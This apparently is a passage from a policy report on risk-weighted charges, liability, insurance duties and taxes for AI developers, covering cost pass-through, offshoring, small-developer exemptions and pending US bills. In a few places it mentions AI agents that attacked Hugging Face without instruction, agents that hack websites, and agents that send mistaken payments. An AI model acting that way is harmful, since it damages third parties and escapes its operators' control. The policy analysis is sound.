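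Splitting the market has no benefit if the two always fail together, or if damage grows only in proportion to the share that fails. In either case, splitting does harm if the smaller developers are even slightly less careful.

For some dangers, the risk rises with the number of developers, even if all are equally careful. A single release may be enough to help someone build a biological weapon. If each developer has an independent 1 per cent chance of making such a release, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 9.6 per cent. A surcharge on size suits outages and faulty updates, but a regulator should leave it out of the charge for this kind of misuse.

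All of this reasoning uses invented numbers. To settle the matter, a regulator would need failure rates for large and small developers doing comparable work.

### Rules that make developers alike

Regulation can itself cause models to fail together. If every developer has to pass the same tests and gets a discount for the same safety filter, their models will tend to share weaknesses, and one attack may work against all of them.

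In the example of A and B, suppose a failure of every deployment would cost $100 billion and damage again grows with the square of the share that fails. If the developers fail independently, each with a 1 per cent chance a year, the expected damage is about $680 million a year. Now suppose the regulator requires both to use the same filter, and they fail only when it does. If the filter cuts the yearly chance of failure to 0.5 per cent, the expected damage falls to $500 million. If it cuts the chance only to 0.75 per cent, the expected damage rises to $750 million, although each developer is safer than before. The shared filter must prevent about a third of failures to offset the loss of independence.

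Common rules can suit simple safeguards that work well, such as releasing updates in stages. Variety among developers matters more for safeguards that attackers can learn to defeat. For those, a regulator could specify how many attacks a model must withstand and let developers choose their own methods, though inspectors would then have to assess several methods instead of one. A fixed table of discounts for approved safeguards is easier to run, but it would push every developer towards the same safeguards.

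## Who would pay, and what law and politics allow

Once a regulator has calculated a charge, it must decide whether to bill the developer that trains the model, the deployer that puts it to use or the cloud provider that rents out the computers it runs on.

### Developer, deployer or cloud provider

| Payer | Control over the risk | Ability to pay | Ease of collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains and updates the model, but often can't see what customers' agents can access | High for ordinary losses, too low for a catastrophe | A few large companies |
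| Deployer | Sets permissions, transfer limits and human approval | Ranges from global banks to one-person firms | Thousands of companies |
| Cloud provider | Can cut off a customer, but knows little about what its agents do | High for the largest providers | A few companies that already meter use |

Control matters most in deciding who should pay, because a charge can prevent harm only if the payer can. Only the developer can hold back a faulty update to a model it runs for everyone, but lowering an agent's transfer limit is up to its deployer alone. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that developers and deployers both shape how a model behaves, which makes it harder to decide who was responsible.

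Suppose a bank could prevent $300,000 a year of harm to outsiders by lowering the limit on its AI agent's transfers, and the resulting delays would cost the bank $100,000 a year. If only the developer pays the charge, the bank has no financial reason to lower the limit. The developer could give the bank a $200,000 discount for lowering it, which would leave each of them $100,000 better off. This works only if the developer can see the limit and the regulator cuts the developer's charge by $300,000.

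Arranging such deals with thousands of customers would be expensive. A regulator could instead bill the developer for most harm, and bill the deployer only if it has made the system more dangerous. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary makes a similar distinction for lawsuits, singling out deployers that substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it.

Cloud providers would be better suited to collecting a tax than to paying it. Under the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, the cloud provider calculates the tax and reports it to the government, but the developer owes the money. Employers similarly calculate the tax that their staff owe on wages.

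### Who bears the cost in the end

The company that receives the bill can pass some of it on to its customers. In a competitive market, economists estimate the share of a small charge that reaches customers with this formula:

**share passed on = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)**

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers cut production when the price they keep falls by 1 per cent. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price they pay rises by 1 per cent. If supply elasticity is 3 and demand elasticity is 1, customers bear three-quarters of the charge. With a charge of $2 a unit, they pay $1.50 more per unit and the developer keeps 50 cents less.

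The formula gives the same result if the government bills customers instead of developers, so in theory the choice of payer doesn't change who bears the charge, though it does affect who can lower the bill by being careful. Nobody yet knows how much of the charge AI developers would actually pass on to customers. A handful of developers may not behave like a competitive market, and Irwin and colleagues list pass-through among the questions economists still need to model.

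A charge can change behaviour even if customers bear all of it. The payment agent in the first section did $2 of harm per million tokens, or 80 cents if a person approved large transfers. Suppose the agent sells for $10 a unit before any charge, human approval costs the developer another 50 cents, and the developer passes every cost on:

| Type of charge | Price without human approval | Price with human approval |
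|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | $10.50 |
| Flat charge of $2 a unit | $12.00 | $12.50 |
| Risk-weighted charge | $12.00 | $11.30 |

The risk-weighted charge makes the safer agent cheaper, so even customers who care only about price will choose it. Under the flat charge, the safer agent still costs 50 cents more, so the charge reduces harm only if customers use agents less.

### When activity moves abroad

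A country that charges developers for training models on its territory gives them a reason to train elsewhere. Faivre and Cen warn that companies might "shop" for the lowest tax and move their computing offshore. The country would then lose the revenue while still being exposed to harm, since a model trained abroad can still send mistaken payments there.

Charging at the point of sale avoids much of this problem. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens in the country where people use them, so moving a data centre would not lower the tax, and countries without data centres would receive some of the revenue.

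Existing laws already charge companies for serving users in a jurisdiction, even if their computers are elsewhere. The RAISE Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, according to the New York State Senate's text. A large developer that moved its computers to Texas would still owe its share of the oversight office's costs if it kept serving New Yorkers. The European platform fee depends on users in the Union, and Meta and TikTok challenged the calculation in court rather than leaving. Both charges are small, however, so they are weak evidence of what companies would do to avoid a large one.

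The European carbon market is a larger test, but its evidence is incomplete. A factory that closes in Germany and reopens outside the Union counts as a reduction in emissions, so the 47 per cent fall that Christoph cites can't show how much production moved. The Union has since extended its carbon price to imports of goods such as steel and cement, which is the same remedy as charging for AI at the point of sale. But customs officers can weigh steel, whereas a tax on imported tokens would depend on billing records.

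A charge on sales also misses harm from training and internal tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Governments would need an international agreement to stop developers from moving that work to the most permissive country. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the leading AI powers could veto such measures.

### When customers switch to uncharged models

A charge can increase harm if it drives customers to a more dangerous model that isn't charged. Suppose customers buy 5 million units a year from the payment agent, each doing $2 of harm, for a total of $10 million. After the charge raises the price, they buy half a million fewer units in total and move another million to an uncharged open-weight agent with weaker safeguards, which does $4 of harm a unit. The 3.5 million remaining units do $7 million of harm and the million that moved do $4 million, so total harm rises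 to $11 million even though customers use less AI.

Charging the companies that host open-weight models for paying customers would reduce this problem, though private use would still escape.

Liability could cover some of the rest. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures written by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It would make a frontier developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any use of those weights, or by any model derived from them, in the five years after publication.

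The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, property damage above $1 billion in a year, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Mistaken payments worth $4 million would fall far short of this definition. The bill also covers only developers that have used a very large amount of computing power, provisionally set at 10²⁶ operations. Deployers could still buy a cheap agent from a smaller developer that doesn't pay the charge, or from a foreign one beyond the reach of American courts.

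### Whether the charge protects large developers

A charge proportional to use costs a small developer no more per unit than a large one, but complying with it may not cost a smaller company less. If audits and risk modelling cost every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion and 10 per cent for one with revenue of $200 million. In Germany, only large banks could afford to use their own risk models, and they increased their lending relative to other banks.

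The usual reply is to exempt small companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, whose introduction of it Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports. It would place its duties on two groups of developers, according to their totals over the previous three years:

| Group | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
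|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer has to meet both conditions, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI and sold nothing would belong to neither group, however dangerous its internal models were. Under the bill, officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

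Copying these thresholds would be a mistake in a charge for risk. An exemption for small developers also gives customers another uncharged product to switch to. A better design would let small developers pay a standard rate, to spare them the paperwork, and fully exempt only models that evaluators judge harmless. A regulator could also leave each developer's first million units free of charge, which would help small companies without creating a sudden bill at a threshold.

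### Fines, audits and duties to insure

Most financial penalties in existing AI laws apply after a breach. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion of turnover, the maximum is €600 million, which is large enough to influence its decisions.

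American states have set much lower limits. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that California's S.B. 53 caps financial penalties at $1 million. It also drops the focus on liability in S.B. 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. New York's RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue over violations and preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm.

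Audit duties, such as those in Illinois's SB 315, make a developer pay for an inspection. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. For very large developers, a licensed outside organisation would also assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each.

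An audit costs about the same whether it finds a model safe or dangerous, so the cost gives a developer little reason to improve. But an assessor who weighed the probability and size of potential harms would produce the estimates that a risk-weighted charge needs. An audit law could therefore make a charge easier to introduce, if the assessors were independent. Under Anthropic's rival proposal, developers might pay the evaluators' salaries, which Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises as a conflict of interest. The German banks' optimistic estimates are some reason to take that criticism seriously.

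A duty to insure, or to prove financial resources, would instead require a developer to show in advance that money exists to pay victims. Trout and the opinion piece in Common Dreams both propose such a duty. The ARCH Act would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes but does not include one. Under the Act, the hypothetical developer in the second section, with $20 billion and a model that could do $100 billion of damage, would still leave $80 billion unpaid if that damage occurred.

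The ARCH Act would reduce that gap in some cases by making every frontier developer that contributed to a model liable for the whole loss. If one developer built the original model and another retrained it, victims could collect everything from whichever had the money. This would not help where a single developer built the model alone.

A duty to insure also gives insurers power over who may operate. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude oil in 2012, which kept most of the world's tankers from carrying it. A law requiring AI insurance would likewise act as a ban if insurers refused to sell it, even if the legislature didn't intend one. Legislators could avoid this by also accepting a bond, a bank guarantee or membership of a mutual.

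### The dispute over existing liability law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Jay Clayton, who heads the president's Super Intelligence Force, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026).

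Existing law may not support these charges. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. According to Stanciuc, Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, while current law held nobody responsible. Eastland adds that courts have few precedents for deciding who pays or how careful a developer must be. Clayton's force has until about 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October, to recommend changes.

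Legislators have proposed very different answers:

| Proposal | When a developer would be liable |
|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Hawley and Murphy | It knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Trahan | Its system caused harm, even if it took reasonable care |
| ARCH Act, a model state bill | Its frontier model caused a catastrophe, regardless of fault |
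| Illinois SB 3444 | It caused a critical harm intentionally or recklessly, or failed to publish its safety protocol and transparency report |

The senators' bill would also make operators liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Trahan's draft focuses on developers and would make it easier for third parties to sue them, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

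SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would by contrast shield developers from liability if they meet its conditions. OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Such a shield would strengthen the case for a charge, because careful developers would no longer expect to pay for the catastrophes they could still cause.

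Opponents of developer liability argue that the blame belongs to whoever misuses the tool. RedState's opinion column *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares Hawley's proposal to making a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. It also raises the concern that liability would slow American developers in their race with China. The comparison fits a criminal who tells a model to write a fraudulent email, but not the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because nobody had told them to do it.

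### Token taxes and public ownership

Token taxes and public-ownership plans would also collect money from AI companies, but they are meant to raise revenue or redistribute wealth. Irwin and colleagues fear that automation will shrink the wages that governments tax for much of their income. In their example, a 10 per cent token tax adds ten cents to each dollar of tokens sold. At that rate, the tax would be $1 a unit on a safe model that sells for $10 and 20 cents a unit on a dangerous one that sells for $2.

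Senator Sanders's bill would collect its tax once, in shares, to start a public investment fund, so a developer that made its models safer the following year would get nothing back. The fund would also give the government a stake in AI companies' profits, which might make it less willing to restrain them.

Faivre and Cen report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Such a tax rises with the amount of computing but does not depend on what the computing is used for.

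One charge could serve both purposes, since a government can spend the proceeds of a risk charge on displaced workers. But a risk charge raises less money if it succeeds in reducing risk. When the payment agent's developer added human approval, its yearly bill fell from $10 million to $4 million. A treasury that relied on the revenue would have a reason to base the charge on something that precautions don't reduce.

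The heads of the leading developers have shown more interest in redistribution. According to Faivre and Cen, Dario Amodei has emphasised taxation as a response to displaced workers, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a fund to share the gains from owning AI. Anthropic has also drafted a safety bill. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, it would require testing, independent evaluation and a security programme, let the government block a dangerous model if a judge approves, and override some state laws. None of the measures in that article is a charge or a duty to insure.

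### Passing a tax by simple majority

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, because a minority can otherwise block them by refusing to end debate. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax can avoid this through budget reconciliation, a procedure for fiscal bills that requires only a simple majority. An AI tax might therefore pass even if a licensing or audit law could not.

In reconciliation, senators can strike provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other aim. A tax per token clearly raises money, but the inspections and reporting duties needed to set its risk weights would be easier to challenge. An exposure-weighted charge might therefore pass with an exposure base but no reliable way to measure risk.

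The politics were shifting at the end of 2026. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) refers to Democratic majorities newly elected in November. Several Democrats already want binding rules. At a September hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" accord with AI companies as unenforceable (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

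Support for making developers pay doesn't extend to every scheme. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley, a Republican, has rejected any exemption from competition law for AI companies. Friedman's plan for rivals to share one another's unpaid losses relies on such an exemption, though a tax that each developer pays separately would not.

President Trump remains the largest obstacle. He has promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry, according to *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026). He could veto a tax that Congress passed through reconciliation, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.
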